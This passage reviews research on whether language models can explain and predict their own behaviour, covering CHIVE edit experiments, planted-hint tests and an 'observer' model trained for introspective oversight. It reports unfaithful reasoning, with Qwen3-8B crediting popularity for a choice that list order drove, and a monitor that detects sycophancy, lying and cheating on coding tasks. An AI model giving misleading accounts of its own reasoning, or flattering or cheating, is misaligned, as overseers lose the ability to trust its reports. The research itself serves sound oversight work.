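A language model can also explain its own behaviour, without any tool for reading its activations, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues judged models unreliable at explaining a decision by describing a change that would alter it. In the 2026 study by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, however, self-explanations reduced predictors' errors.

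Hong and Roth also found that explanations helped, by about the same amount whether the model had reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for their weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. The judges were allowed to decide that they couldn't infer an answer, so some of the gain may have come from explanations making them more willing to give one, rather than from better understanding. Without an explanation, the weaker judge scored only 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing.

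Ordinary self-explanations did not help any of five predictors on CHIVE's claims. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this result differs from the favourable one in the study by Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. That study asked models about decisions based on a few clearly listed facts, whereas CHIVE looks for strange behaviour in long, messy prompts.

Written reasoning can fail in the same way. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the investigator moved the show from first on the list to last, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

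### Training models on the results of edits

The results of CHIVE's edits can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed each model one of its own transcripts and a proposed edit, and trained it to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. On new claims, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which received the same transcripts but no special training.

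The larger model had investigated itself to produce its training data, so its improvement didn't come from copying a stronger model.

The researchers then tried a different task, in which they planted a hint in the prompt. Either a user gave an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, or an exam question came with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model had to say whether its answer would change without the hint. The correct reply was "yes" in half the cases, so guessing gives 50%. These approximate accuracies follow from the published error rates:

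| Predictor | Qwen3-8B: opinion | Qwen3-8B: exam hint | Qwen3.5-397B: opinion | Qwen3.5-397B: exam hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 50% | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| The model after training | 87% | 65% | 56% | 72% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 83% | 65% | 80% |

Training improved results in every column, although none of the training data came from this task. The larger model still output "yes" too rarely, which limited its accuracy.

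Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model became better at recognising when a hint had influenced it, but the smaller one did not. On CHIVE's own claims, the trained explanations misled strong predictors because they confidently described specific edits that often did not work.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A model that predicts its own behaviour may be using information about its internal state that an outside observer lacks. Researchers call this privileged access. Or the model may only have learned from its training examples how it tends to behave. To distinguish these explanations, researchers train a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model has privileged access, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second model does.

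Karvonen and colleagues ran this comparison in both directions with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 23,944 examples each time. Neither model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. Li, Guo and colleagues had earlier found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but their study used only planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may be fragile, or that their more varied task needs more training data for the advantage to appear.

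A later study points the other way. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about itself in a separate "observer" role. They first trained it to predict its own responses and to recognise hidden instructions. They then used reinforcement learning on further questions, including the results of CHIVE-style edits. For these, the observer gave a probability p that the edited prompt would produce the behaviour, and its penalty was

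(p − q)²

where q is the rate the researchers had measured. The observer scored an average AUROC of 0.907 at detecting problems such as sycophancy, lying and cheating on programming tasks. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

Privileged access probably doesn't explain all of this large gap. Another outside model, which read the transcripts without any special training, scored 0.828. The two larger models may therefore have done badly partly because the training suited them poorly, and not only because they lacked access to Qwen's internal state. The edits added little to the 0.907, since the first stage of training alone reached about 0.904 in a separate comparison. They may have helped more when the observer reasoned before answering. In that condition, its score rose from 0.719 to 0.823 during reinforcement learning, roughly matching an outside monitor that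 also reasoned.

The study also didn't train Qwen on data about the other two models. If Qwen predicted them better than they predicted themselves, it would simply be the better learner. If each model did best at predicting itself, that would be much stronger evidence of privileged access.
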